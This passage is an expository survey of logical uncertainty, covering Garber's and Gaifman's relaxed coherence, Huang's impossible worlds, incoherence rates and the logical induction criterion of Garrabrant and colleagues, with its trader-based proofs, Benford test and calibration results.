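| Second agent | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 |

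Garber's rule allows a logical discovery to support a theory, but it does not explain why Einstein's discovery should have done so.

For the digit of pi, let $T$ be a set of axioms strong enough to compute it, and let $E_d$ be the sentence that the digit is $d$. If the agent is certain of $T$, the rule gives $P(E_d) \ge P(T \vdash E_d)$. If the agent also knows that no two of the $E_d$ are true together, the probabilities of the ten sentences $T \vdash E_d$ add up to at most 1. The agent may give each of these sentences probability 1/10.

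Knowing every propositional tautology is still far too much for a bounded agent. Binary multiplication is a fixed series of operations on bits, so for any 600-digit number one can write "this number has no factor between $10^{200}$ and $10^{250}$" as a long propositional formula. If the claim is true, the formula is a tautology, and Garber's agent must be certain of it. An agent that always met this standard could factor large numbers.

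### A finite set of sentences

Gaifman returned to the subject in 2004, in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*. He proposed that an agent's probabilities need to be coherent only within the finite set of sentences it is considering. One way to make this precise is to count a proof only if all its lines are in the set. A sentence with such a proof must have probability 1, and the probabilities of two sentences need to add up to that of their disjunction only if the set contains a proof that they exclude each other.

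Suppose an agent is considering whether 8,633 is prime. If its set contains little more than the sentence "8,633 is prime" and its negation, the agent may give the sentence probability 0.3. Once it adds "89 × 97 = 8,633", with the lines that verify the product and connect it to the definition of a prime, the set contains a refutation and the probability has to be 0. Similarly, for the digit of pi, a set that contains the ten possible answers and a proof that exactly one is right allows a probability of 1/10 for each. The agent would have to change these values only if it added the lines of the computation, which has far too many lines to add.

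Unlike Garber's agent, a bounded agent can meet this standard. A program can find every proof inside the set by going through the sentences repeatedly and marking those that follow in one step from sentences it has already marked. Each pass either marks at least one more sentence or ends the search, so the program makes at most one more pass than there are sentences.

Requiring coherence only within a set of sentences does not determine how the old probabilities should carry over when the set grows. It also lets an agent avoid assigning probability 1 to an unwelcome theorem by leaving one line of the proof out of the set.

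### Impossible worlds

In epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, an agent knows a sentence if the sentence is true in every world the agent can't exclude. If all these worlds are logically possible, any consequence of what the agent knows is also true in all of them, so the agent is logically omniscient. In 1975 Jaakko Hintikka proposed adding "impossible possible worlds", which contain a contradiction too deep for the agent to have noticed.

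Huang (2019), in *On Learning to Prove*, turns this into a theory of probability, using descriptions of worlds that Hintikka had devised earlier. Each description has a bounded quantifier depth, which is the largest number of quantifiers nested inside one another. Daniel Huang's example is a language whose only relation is $<$, for sentences of depth 2 such as "for every x there is a smaller y". One builds the descriptions in four steps:

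1. For one individual x, either $x < x$ or not. This gives 2 descriptions.
2. A second individual y adds three questions: whether $x < y$, whether $y < x$ and whether $y < y$. There are 8 sets of answers.
3. A kind of individual specifies whether $x < x$ and, for each of the 8 sets of answers, whether some y fits it. There are $2 \times 2^8 = 512$ kinds.
4. A world specifies, for each kind, whether any individual of that kind exists. There are $2^{512}$ worlds, or more than $10^{154}$.

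The worlds are mutually exclusive, and every sentence of depth 2 is equivalent to a disjunction of worlds. The agent distributes its probability over the worlds, and the probability of a sentence is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in its disjunction.

Many of the worlds are impossible. Since y may be the same individual as x, something must always stand to x as x stands to itself. Half of the 512 kinds violate this, which one can see by examining each kind alone. Other contradictions appear only when kinds are compared. For example, a world may be described as containing only one kind of individual, which has something above it and nothing below it. But whatever is above such an individual has something below it, so it must belong to a different kind.

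Further contradictions appear only at greater depth, when one fills in how more individuals relate to each other. *Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (Huang, 2020) cites Hintikka's result that if a world is impossible, a simple check eventually finds a contradiction in every way of filling it in. But no program can compute the required depth in advance, since it could then decide whether any first-order sentence is consistent.

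Applying this to the digit of pi requires relations for arithmetic and worlds that contain enough axioms to compute the digit. These worlds fall into ten groups, one for each digit, and nine of the groups contain only impossible worlds. Huang calls an agent reasonable if it never gives probability 0 to a possibility it has not refuted. A reasonable agent therefore gives each digit a positive probability until it has refuted every world in that digit's group.

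Huang's 2020 paper also contains a formula for the sizes of these probabilities. The agent has a theorem prover with limited resources and a stock of $M$ known models. Its belief in a description is 0 if the prover refutes the description, and otherwise

$$1 - \frac{\text{number of known models in which the description is false}}{M + \alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant that keeps the belief above 0. The agent then divides the probability of each description among its more detailed versions in proportion to its beliefs in them. For example, let $M = 4$ and $\alpha = 1$, and suppose a description with probability 0.3 has three more detailed versions. The prover refutes one of them, one is true in a single known model and one is true in none. The beliefs are 0, 2/5 and 1/5, so the probabilities are 0, 0.2 and 0.1.

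These numbers are probabilities over descriptions, but two logically equivalent sentences can have different probabilities because their disjunctions can contain different impossible worlds that the agent has not refuted. Huang considers this necessary because an agent would need a complete theorem prover to always give equivalent sentences equal probabilities. The formula helps little with the digit of pi. All models of $T$ agree on the digit, and finding it in any of them would require the computation that the agent can't carry out. Models of other theories give no information about it either.

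The number of descriptions grows so fast with depth that Huang calls the analysis a thought experiment. He suggests reducing the number by treating some combinations of properties as indistinguishable, although this would leave some theorems unprovable. He also describes a game in which programs could learn their beliefs by playing against themselves, as Go programs do, but he has not implemented it.

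### How incoherent an agent is

Seidenfeld and colleagues object that a real person's ignorance may not match any of the boundaries that Garber, Gaifman and others draw. For example, a mathematician may overlook a simple propositional consequence but see a difficult geometrical one at once. They add that none of these proposals includes a theory of how the agent should use its modified probabilities to make decisions.

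They also examine an idea of Good's, in which an assistant, the "Statistician's Stooge", keeps the agent coherent by withholding information. In their example, the agent knows pi to five decimals. The assistant draws random points from a circle and reports how often they fall in a square with its corners on the circle, so the chance of a hit is $2/\pi$. The assistant does not tell the agent the region's shape, so the agent can coherently treat the chance as unknown and begin with a uniform prior. After $10^{16}$ draws, the proportion of hits is 0.63661977236, and the agent is more than 99.9% sure that the chance lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The assistant, who knows that the chance is $2/\pi$, converts this into a probability of at least 0.999 that the sixth decimal of pi is 2.

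The method depends on finding a substitute quantity that captures exactly what the agent does not know, and Seidenfeld and colleagues see no general way to find one. The method is also slow, since each further digit requires about a hundred times as many draws. Sampling to find the $10^{100}$-th digit would take far longer than computing it.

One proposal is to admit that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent and measure how incoherent it is. Rounding coherent probabilities to ten decimal places or to two can make them incoherent, but rounding to two is plainly worse. A sure loss alone is a poor measure of incoherence, because a bookmaker can double it by doubling the stakes. Dividing the loss by an amount at risk, such as the sum of the maximum possible losses on each trade, corrects for this.

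Take an agent that will buy tickets on three events at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, where exactly one of the events will happen. If it buys all three, it pays 1.5 and gets back 1, for a sure loss of 0.5. The agent's own risk is the 1.5 it paid. The bookmaker risks 0.4 on the first ticket, 0.3 on the second and 0.8 on the third, which is also 1.5. The bookmaker can do better relative to its own risk by leaving out the third ticket:

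| Tickets the agent buys | Sure loss | Loss relative to the agent's risk | Loss relative to the bookmaker's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.5 | 0.5/1.5 = 1/3 | 0.5/1.5 = 1/3 |
| First and second | 0.3 | 0.3/1.3 ≈ 0.23 | 0.3/0.7 = 3/7 |

The guaranteed rate of loss is the highest ratio of the agent's guaranteed loss to the agent's risk, here 1/3. The guaranteed rate of gain is the highest ratio of the bookmaker's guaranteed gain to the bookmaker's risk, here 3/7.

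Neither rate works well for a digit of pi. If the digit is 7, an agent that sells a ticket on 7 for 0.10 is certain to lose 0.90, which is also the most it can lose, so its rate of loss is 1. At a price of 0.99 the rate would still be 1, although that price is much closer to the true value of 1. For such cases Seidenfeld and colleagues divide the loss by the size of the stake and call the result the neutral rate. For a single price, the neutral rate is the distance between the price and the true value, which is 0.90 for a price of 0.10 and 0.01 for a price of 0.99.

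An incoherent agent still has a reason to use Bayes' rule. Suppose its prices for three exclusive and exhaustive events are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which sum to 0.9. It must then price a bet on the third event against the first that is called off if the second happens. The formula for conditional probability gives 0.4/(0.2 + 0.4) = 2/3, and this price does not increase the agent's rate of loss. In the example of the circle and the square, an agent that knows the shape of the region can start from the incoherent uniform prior and apply Bayes' rule to the draws. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that its probabilities then almost surely concentrate on $2/\pi$, while its neutral rate falls to 0.

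An agent that is uncertain about a remote digit of pi can't calculate its neutral rate, because the calculation requires knowing the digit. A better-informed observer can use the rate to grade the agent's prices afterward. Bayes' rule helps the agent only if the agent can obtain relevant data.

### Is omniscience a requirement of rationality?

In *Logical Ignorance and Logical Learning*, Richard Pettigrew (2021) builds on Hacking's idea and argues that a limited agent can be rational without being logically omniscient. He thinks ideal agents, which have no limits on computation or storage, must still be omniscient.

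An argument about accuracy supports the relaxed standard, as does the betting argument. Suppose an agent gives $A$ probability 0.6 and $\neg A$ probability 0.5, and its inaccuracy is the sum of the squared distances from the truth. Its inaccuracy is $0.4^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.41$ if $A$ is true and 0.61 if $A$ is false. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 would give 0.405 and 0.605, so they are more accurate in both cases. The same reasoning applies to any prices that are not a weighted average of the agent's personal worlds. It does not apply to a price of 0.10 for each possible value of an unknown digit of pi. Certainty about the right value would be more accurate, but no single alternative is more accurate in all ten personal worlds.

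Personal worlds also allow a partial answer to Savage's question about the cost of thinking. If naming the right digit wins 50 dollars, an agent that gives each digit 1/10 expects to win 5 dollars by guessing and 50 by computing the digit first. The computation is therefore worth up to 45 dollars, and the agent can rationally remain ignorant of the digit if computing it costs more than that. But estimating the cost also takes thought, as does deciding whether to estimate it, so at some point the agent has to stop without having calculated that it should.

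Mattias Skipper and Jens Christian Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for Non-ideal Agents* (2022), complain that some ways of avoiding omniscience just replace it with another idealisation, while others leave the agent with no logical competence at all. Garber's truth tables are an example of the first, and Hacking's agent that has ruled out nothing is an example of the second. Skipper and Bjerring instead tie the requirements on an agent's beliefs to what it can infer with the resources it has. This seems the right kind of standard for criticising an agent, since the agent is then at fault only for missing consequences it could have inferred. Someone who assigns probability 0.90 to both a claim and its negation could correct the error with a moment's thought, but someone who assigns 0.10 to a particular value of a remote digit of pi has made no such error.

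### Which number to assign

Suppose one agent assigns probability 0.10 to each possible value of the $10^{100}$-th digit, and another assigns 0.91 to 7 and 0.01 to every other value. Neither has computed anything that bears on this digit. Hacking's standard permits both assignments because they are weighted averages of the same ten personal worlds. Garber's rule and coherence within a finite set also permit both. Both agents are reasonable in Huang's sense, because neither gives an unrefuted value probability 0. The neutral rate ranks the agents, but the ranking depends on the unknown digit. The second agent does better if the digit is 7 (0.09 against 0.90) and worse if it is anything else (0.99 against 0.90).

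Most people would still think 0.10 is the better price for 7. Symmetry among the ten values is a weak reason for it, because an agent that divides the cases into "7" and "not 7" could use symmetry to justify 0.50. A better reason is that about a tenth of the computed digits are 7s, and nobody has found a simple pattern in where they occur. To use this evidence, the agent needs a rule for deciding which known digits are relevant and how closely its price should follow the frequency of 7s among them. None of these standards supplies such a rule. An agent that priced 7 at 0.91 for digit after digit would lose steadily as the digits became known, and logical induction rules out unlimited losses of this kind.

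## Logical induction

One can test whether a reasoner makes good use of frequencies by asking it about numbers far too large to compute. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, use the numbers $3\uparrow^n 3$, which come from the rules

$$3\uparrow^1 k = 3^k,\qquad 3\uparrow^n 1 = 3,\qquad 3\uparrow^n k = 3\uparrow^{n-1}\bigl(3\uparrow^n (k-1)\bigr).$$

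For n = 1 this gives 27, and for n = 2 it gives $3^{27}$, or 7,625,597,484,987. For n = 3 it gives a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below it. Probably nobody will ever know its first digit.

All these numbers are powers of 3, and the first digits of the powers of 3 provably follow Benford's law, under which the digit d appears first with frequency $\log_{10}(1 + 1/d)$. This is about 30.1% for the digit 1, 17.6% for 2 and 4.6% for 9. So without a shortcut for finding the digit, the sensible probability for "the first digit of $3\uparrow^n 3$ is 1" is about 0.301. A program passes the Benford test if its probabilities for these sentences approach $\log_{10} 2$ as n grows, even though it runs for far too little time to compute the digits.

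Coherence in the limit does not help with this test. A coherent limit gives each of these sentences probability 0 or 1, but a program can assign any probabilities before the limit. It could give each sentence probability 0.99 until it had computed the digit, and from n = 3 onward it will never compute the digit in practice.

It is easy to pass the test by writing the number 0.30103 into the program. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore generalise the test to every sequence of sentences that looks like the flips of a biased coin. Let W be a program of k(W) bits that quickly selects some of the sentences in the sequence, and let r(m, W) be the share of provable sentences among the first m that it selects. The sequence is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a constant c such that, for every such W and every m from 3 up to the number of sentences W selects,

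$$|r(m, W) - p| < \frac{c\,k(W)\sqrt{\log\log m}}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

The margin on the right shrinks about as fast as the law of the iterated logarithm allows for real coin flips. For some c, such flips stay within the margin with probability 1. A simple rule therefore can't pick out a subsequence whose frequency differs noticeably from p for long. The first digits of $3\uparrow^n 3$ plausibly form an irreducible pattern, but this has not been proved.

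The program that passes this general test works by staging an argument over each candidate probability q for a sentence:

1. An objector names a class of sentences that contains the sentence in question.
2. A defender replies with another class that contains it.
3. The program looks at the sentences in both classes that a time-limited proof search has settled, and compares the share of provable ones with q.
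4. It charges q a penalty that grows with the mismatch and with the length of the defender's program. The longer the objector's program, the less the mismatch counts.

The program tries all short objectors and defenders and returns the probability q whose worst objection has the lowest penalty. Suppose the sentence belongs to an irreducible pattern with probability p. If q is close to p, the defender can always reply with the pattern itself, because p is also the frequency in the pattern's simple subclasses. If q is far from p, the objector names the pattern, and no short reply can change the frequency. The running time on the N-th sentence is $O(T(N)\,N^4 \log T(N))$, where T(N) is the time limit for each simulation.

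Garrabrant and colleagues could not determine whether this program's probabilities converge for undecidable sentences. They left open whether any program could both pass the general test and converge to a coherent probability.

### Recognising logical relations early

*Inductive Coherence* starts from the relations between sentences instead of their frequencies. Let $M_n(A)$ be a program's n-th guess for the probability of A, and call a sequence of sentences quickly computable if a program can write out the n-th one in time polynomial in n. The guesses are inductively coherent over a theory T if

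1. the guesses for a contradiction approach 0;
2. $M_n(A_n)$ converges whenever the sequence is quickly computable and T proves that each $A_n$ implies $A_{n+1}$; and
3. $M_n(A_n) + M_n(B_n) + M_n(C_n)$ approaches 1 whenever the three sequences are quickly computable and T proves, for each n, that exactly one of $A_n$, $B_n$ and $C_n$ is true.

These conditions do not limit the lengths of the proofs. Suppose T proves that $A_n$ and $B_n$ are equivalent for each n, but the shortest proofs become extremely long as n grows. Exactly one of $A_n$, $\neg A_n$ and a contradiction is true, and the same holds for $B_n$, $\neg A_n$ and a contradiction. By the third condition both sums approach 1, so $M_n(A_n) - M_n(B_n)$ approaches 0. For large n, the guesses for $A_n$ and $B_n$ are therefore nearly equal at round n, long before anyone could find the n-th proof. Applying the conditions to sequences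 that repeat one sentence forever also gives coherence in the limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues construct such guesses by changing Demski's random process to draw programs that list sentences instead of drawing the sentences one at a time. But inductive coherence has no condition about frequencies. For the nine possible first digits of $3\uparrow^n 3$, it requires only that the probabilities add up to about 1, so giving each digit a probability of 1/9 satisfies it as well as following Benford's law does.

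### The criterion

*Logical Induction* obtains both properties from a single requirement about betting. In the classical Dutch book argument, the bookmaker can use any logical fact, so only a logically omniscient agent is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues allow only bookmakers whose strategies an efficient program can generate, and the agent fails only if a bookmaker's winnings are unlimited. The requirement has four parts.

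- A deductive process is a program that publishes a finite set $D_n$ of sentences on each day n and never withdraws any. In the standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.
- A market is a program that gives every sentence A a price $P_n(A)$ on each day n. The prices are fractions from 0 to 1, and a share of A is worth 1 if A is true and nothing otherwise.
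- A trader issues an order each day to buy or sell certain numbers of shares at the day's prices. Each number is a formula built from the prices up to that day and fixed fractions, using addition, multiplication, maximum and the reciprocal of a quantity that is at least 1. It is therefore a continuous function of the prices.
- A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out its order for day n in time polynomial in n.

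For example, a trader might compare the prices of A and its double negation $\neg\neg A$, then buy shares of the cheaper sentence and sell the same number of the more expensive one, with the number of shares equal to the price difference. If A costs 0.40 and $\neg\neg A$ costs 0.55, the trader buys 0.15 shares of A for 0.06 and sells 0.15 shares of $\neg\neg A$ for 0.0825. It keeps 0.0225 whether or not A is true.

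Most trades are not so safe, and the criterion needs a way to value shares in unsettled sentences. An assignment of "true" or "false" to all sentences is a plausible world on day n if it obeys the truth tables and makes every sentence in $D_n$ true. As in Eisenstat's prior, truth tables treat a quantified sentence as a single unit. A trader's worth in a plausible world is its cash plus the value its shares would have there. On any day, a trader therefore has a range of plausible worths, which changes as new theorems rule out worlds.

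A trader exploits the market if the trader's worth, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A market that satisfies this criterion is called a logical inductor over the deductive process.

A trader can exploit a market even if none of the shares it buys ever pays out. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys 10 shares of A at 0.20 and 10 shares of B at 0.30, for 5 in total. Once the deductive process publishes "A or B", at least one of A and B is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least 10 and the trader is ahead by at least 5. If it could keep making such trades forever, it would exploit the market.

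The plausible worlds resemble Hacking's personal worlds, since both sets shrink as proofs arrive. But Hacking required an agent's prices to be a weighted average of its worlds at all times. A logical inductor's prices may violate that requirement on a given day, as long as no efficient trader can turn the violations into unlimited gains.

### A trader that buys theorems

Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but PA cannot prove the general statement that it does. Let $A_n$ be the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Each $A_n$ is quick to write down, and PA can prove it by tracing the program's run on input n, but that run may be very long.

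Imagine a market in which the price of $A_n$ on day n keeps falling to 0.85 or less. A trader waits for this to happen, buys one share, and buys nothing more until the deductive process has published that sentence. It then starts again. Its first two purchases might go like this:

| Day | Event | Lowest plausible worth | Highest plausible worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Buys a share of $A_{10}$ at 0.80 | −0.80 | 0.20 |
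| 1,000 | $A_{10}$ appears as a theorem | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | Buys a share of $A_{1001}$ at 0.85 | −0.65 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000,000 | $A_{1001}$ appears as a theorem | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The trader never risks more than 0.85, and each completed round earns it at least 0.15. If the price fell to 0.85 infinitely often, the trader's worth would grow without limit, however long each round took. A logical inductor's price can therefore fall to 0.85 only finitely many times. The same holds for any other price below 1, so the price of $A_n$ on day n approaches 1.

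An order must vary continuously with the prices, so the trader cannot jump from no share to a whole one at a threshold. It can instead buy nothing at 0.90 or above, one share at 0.85 or below, and a proportionate fraction in between. The trader may also lack the time to keep up with the deductive process, in which case it simulates the process more slowly and waits until the simulation reaches the theorem.

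### How the algorithm finds its prices

A computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues combines three procedures. One sets prices that a single trader cannot beat, another keeps a trader within a budget, and the last merges all the efficiently computable traders into one.

A trader sees the prices before it trades, but the rules require its orders to be continuous in the prices. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 0.50". A trader that bought χ below 0.50 and sold it at 0.50 or above would profit at any price, but the rules exclude this trader because its order jumps at 0.50. A continuous order that is positive at low prices and negative at high ones must be zero somewhere in between, so the market can set a price at which the trader does nothing.

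When the day's order covers several sentences, the argument uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which every continuous map from a cube of any dimension to itself leaves some point unmoved. Here the cube consists of all possible price lists for those sentences. The map raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, stopping at 0 or 1. At a point that the map leaves unmoved, the trader either doesn't trade a given sentence, buys it at a price of 1, or sells it at a price of 0. None of these can earn the trader anything in any world.

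The fixed point may involve irrational numbers, but the market's prices have to be fractions. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) restates the algorithm as a brute-force search through fractions, with an error of at most $2^{-n}$ on day n. If the trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ on each day n, its total gain is at most 1.

To keep a trader within a budget, the algorithm calculates before each order the lowest plausible worth the trader could have afterward. This calculation is finite because the trader holds shares in finitely many sentences, which have finitely many combinations of truth values to check. In the restatement by Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, the algorithm cancels any order that could bankrupt the trader. This rule, taken literally, can make the order jump to zero as prices cross a threshold, and then Brouwer's theorem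 no longer applies. Shrinking the order gradually avoids the problem.

The remaining step is to list all the efficiently computable traders and give them budgets with a finite total, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A trader that needs to risk 1,000 can make its trades at a tiny fraction of their size, which slows its gains but does not limit them. On day n, the algorithm adds up the orders of the first n traders and treats the total as a single firm's order. It then sets prices to limit the firm's profit.

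If some efficient trader could exploit the resulting market, its contribution to the firm's worth would grow without limit. The other traders together can't lose more than their budgets, so the firm's worth would also grow without limit. But the prices are set against the firm so that it can gain only a bounded amount. So no efficient trader can exploit the market, and the market satisfies the criterion.

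The algorithm is very slow because it has to simulate a growing list of traders, check combinations of truth values and search for prices by trial and error. Garrabrant and colleagues write that it uses its resources inefficiently, and they regard it as theoretically interesting but impractical. Limiting the traders to, say, quadratic time would allow a faster inductor, but that inductor would miss more patterns.

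No algorithm can compute the prices of a logical inductor over PA in polynomial time. Suppose one did, and let $\chi_n$ be the sentence "the price of $\chi_n$ on day n is below 0.50". An efficient program could then compute that price and write down whichever of $\chi_n$ and $\neg\chi_n$ is true. The sentences it writes are theorems of PA, so their day-n prices must approach 1 as n grows. But if $\chi_n$ is true, its price is below 0.50, and if it is false, the price of $\neg\chi_n$ is at most about 0.50, because trading also forces the prices of a sentence and its negation to add up to about 1. The prices of the written sentences therefore cannot approach 1, which is a contradiction.

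### What the criterion guarantees in the limit

The price of each sentence converges. If the price of A fell below 0.40 and rose above 0.60 infinitely often, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain more than 0.20 each time.

The limiting prices of a logical inductor over PA also form a coherent probability over PA, because a trader could exploit incoherent prices. If a theorem's price stayed at 0.95, a trader could buy a share every day after the deductive process had published the theorem and gain 0.05 a day. If A and B exclude each other and the price of "A or B" converged to something other than the sum of their prices, a trader could buy whichever side was cheaper and sell the other. By Gaifman's theorem, the limiting prices therefore define a measure over the completions of PA. Like every coherent probability over PA that a program can approximate in the limit, they violate the Gaifman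 condition.

If PA neither proves nor refutes a sentence, its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price of such a sentence fell toward 0. A trader with 1 to spend could buy one share for at most 0.50 when the price is below 1/2, another for at most 0.25 when it is below 1/4, and so on, without ever running out of money. Since the deductive process never refutes the sentence, there would always be a plausible world in which every share is worth 1, so the trader's plausible worth would have no upper limit. The criterion rules this out only because it counts plausible worth as a gain, even if none of the shares ever pays out.

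Garrabrant and colleagues also give a lower bound for the limiting price of any sentence that the theory does not refute. The bound is a positive constant times $2^{-\kappa}$, where κ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence, so simpler sentences have a higher guaranteed minimum. A separate theorem covers theories with infinitely many axioms. For example, if set theory is consistent, an inductor that starts from pure logic gives positive probability in the limit to all the axioms of set theory being true together.

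An inductor over PA never becomes certain that PA is consistent, but it does become nearly certain of finite versions of the claim. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to "no proof of 0 = 1 in PA has f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches 1 as n increases.

### Guarantees before the proof arrives

Convergence and coherence in the limit were already available from Demski's prior, and Eisenstat's prior reaches a coherent limit too. What logical induction adds are the guarantees about sentences that are still unproved. The theorem behind the trader in the table is provability induction: if an efficient program lists theorems $A_1, A_2, A_3, \dots$, then

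$$\lim_{n \to \infty} P_n(A_n) = 1.$$

If an efficiently computable sequence $A_1, A_2, \ldots$ lists only refutable sentences, the price of $A_n$ on day n converges to 0. The sequence must be efficient to compute, but the proofs may be arbitrarily long. Once the price of $A_n$ is near 1 on day n, it stays near 1 on all later days, apart from errors that vanish as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with how G. H. Hardy could come to believe Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough earlier ones.

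"Day n" is the nth step of the algorithm, and computing one day's prices may take longer than finding a short proof. The comparison with proof search is still meaningful because, for any particular inductor, the time needed to compute all prices up to day n is a fixed computable function of n, and there are efficient lists of theorems whose shortest proofs outgrow that function. On such a list, the inductor's day-n price for the nth theorem approaches 1, although writing down the proof would take longer than computing all prices up to day n.

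Similar guarantees cover relations between sentences. For the slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2, the prices of its three possible outputs on input n add up to about 1 by day n, even if nobody can predict which output is correct. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the sum of the seven prices approaches 3. More generally, the prices come to satisfy any linear inequality among truth values that always holds and that an efficient program can list. Inductive coherence is a special case.

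When logical relations don't help predict which sentences are true, the prices follow the frequency of true ones. An efficiently listed sequence of sentences, each of which the theory proves or refutes, is pseudorandom with frequency p if every efficient method of selecting infinitely many of them yields the same limiting frequency p of true ones. The selection may depend continuously on the market's prices and may give sentences fractional weights. On such a sequence, $P_n(A_n)$ approaches p. If the price kept dropping noticeably below p, a trader could buy on those days and gain on average, because the frequency of true sentences on those days would still be p.

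This settles the Benford test, provided that the first digits of $3\uparrow^n 3$ are pseudorandom in this sense. The price of "the first digit of $3\uparrow^n 3$ is 1" on day n then approaches 0.30103. It also supplies a limited form of the rule that was missing for pi. Let $A_n$ be "the $10^n$-th digit of pi is 7". If no efficient method picks out a subsequence with more or fewer 7s, the price of $A_n$ on day n approaches 0.10. The exponent is needed because a program can compute the n-th digit of pi in time polynomial in n, so the price of "the n-th digit is 7" must approach its truth value, 1 or 0, rather than 0.10.

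The $10^{100}$-th digit is the hundredth case in this sequence, and no theorem constrains its price on day 100. A logical inductor remains one even if we change all its prices on any finite number of days, for example by setting them all to 0 on day 23. An agent that prices one digit at 0.91 has therefore not violated the criterion, because a violation would require it to keep making such mistakes forever.

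*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), an introduction to the subject for mathematicians, suggests a use for logical induction where this restriction also matters. A program may have to decide whether to cooperate with another program whose code it can read. If it requires a proof that the other will cooperate, it learns nothing when it fails to find one within its time limit. Logical induction would instead give it a probability that the other will cooperate. However, the guarantees apply to an endless series of such encounters, not to any single one.

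### Calibration

A reasoner is calibrated if about 80% of the sentences that it prices at 0.80 are true. Whether this is a fair requirement depends on how the truth values of the sentences are correlated. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on. The sentences in each cluster are all true if a particular remote digit of pi, different for each cluster, is even, and all false otherwise. A price of 0.50 is right for each sentence. But after a cluster of a million true sentences, at least nine tenths of all the sentences so far are true, and if the next cluster of ten million is false, at least nine tenths are then false.

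The theorem on calibration allows for this. Take an efficiently listed sequence of sentences that the theory settles, and consider the days on which the price of the n-th sentence lies between, say, 0.79 and 0.81. If there are infinitely many such days and the frequency of true sentences on them converges, it converges to a value in that range. If the frequency keeps swinging, as it does for the clusters, it still comes arbitrarily close to the range infinitely often. (The exact statement gives days near the edges of the range less weight, so that the selection is continuous.)

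Calibration alone is a weak property. A forecaster can improve its record at 0.80 by assigning that probability to sentences already known to be true. The more useful result concerns bias, the average difference between the prices and the truth values. If the market gets good feedback, the bias tends to 0 on any subsequence that can be selected efficiently from the prices. Good feedback means that an efficient program can determine the truth values of earlier sentences in the subsequence before the next one arrives. Without it, the bias is only guaranteed to return near 0 infinitely often.

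None of these results covers undecidable sentences, because the theory neither proves nor disproves them and so provides no truth value to compare with the market's prices.

### Conditioning and self-reference

Conditioning a logical inductor's prices on a sentence A gives a logical inductor over the original theory with A added. One can therefore start with an inductor over pure logic, condition on the axioms of PA day by day, and obtain an inductor over PA. On early days, the ratio that defines a conditional probability may exceed 1, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap it at 1. For example, if "A and B" is priced at 0.12 and B at 0.01, the probability of A given B would be 12 without the cap. These anomalies fade as the prices become more coherent.

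The sentences may also refer to the market. Let $\chi_n$ now be "the price of $\chi_n$ on day n is below 0.80". If the price were noticeably below 0.80, the sentence would be true and traders would buy it, and if the price were noticeably above, they would sell. As n grows, the price on day n approaches 0.80 so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on. A related theorem shows that the inductor has a form of trust in its own later prices.

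### No timetable, and one source of evidence

The guarantees that apply before a proof is found all describe what happens as n grows, with no deadline. Mennen, who separates resolvable statements from the rest of mathematics, considers such guarantees useless in practice. In general, no program can calculate a deadline. Suppose one could calculate, for every sentence, a day after which its price stays above 2/3 if it is a theorem and below 1/3 if it is refutable. The prices after those days would then yield a separator for PA, which does not exist.

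Mennen hopes to do better for resolvable statements alone. One could open the market for a sentence only after the deductive process has proved that the theory settles it. The impossibility argument then fails, because one can easily compute a deadline by waiting until the answer appears. A useful deadline would have to come earlier than that, and restricting the market does not by itself provide one.

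Under the criterion, the limiting price of an undecidable sentence cannot be 0 or 1. Mennen complains that the criterion implies nothing else about this price, which is slightly too strong. Coherence also ties the limiting prices of different sentences together, so that a sentence never ends up more probable than its consequences, and there is the lower bound for simple sentences, although its constant depends on the inductor. For an undecidable sentence α, one can condition an inductor over PA on either α or ¬α, or mix the resulting probabilities. The axioms therefore allow widely different probabilities for α, and the criterion doesn't determine how confident a mathematician should be in it.

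Mennen's other complaint is that all of an inductor's evidence comes from the proofs of one formal system. An inductor over PA never uses the set-theoretic proof of α. Switching to set theory as the deductive process would supply that proof, but the same question would arise about the consistency of set theory. Mennen argues that no single formal system accounts for all the evidence about mathematics, which might include physical experiments and the intuitions of experienced mathematicians. He thinks an algorithm that weighed all of this evidence correctly would be a huge advance in the philosophy of mathematics.

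The framework can accommodate some wider evidence. A deductive process need not publish only theorems of PA, and conditioning can add new axioms. An inductor over PA also comes to assign high probability to the claim that any given consistent, effectively axiomatised theory yields no contradiction within any specified number of steps. Traders can also use heuristics. For example, a randomised test for prime numbers gives good evidence but not a proof. A trader cannot make random choices, but it can run the test with pseudorandom ones, and one participant in the discussion of Mennen's argument expects little loss from that. But someone has to decide which sentences the deductive process may publish, and the criterion does not help with that decision.

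### Provability or truth

A market that pays out only when somebody finds a proof seems to measure how likely a claim is to be proved, rather than how likely it is to be true. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh observe that real prediction markets on open-ended questions often have this fault. In such a market, the prices of an undecidable A and of ¬A should both fall to 0, since neither share ever pays out.

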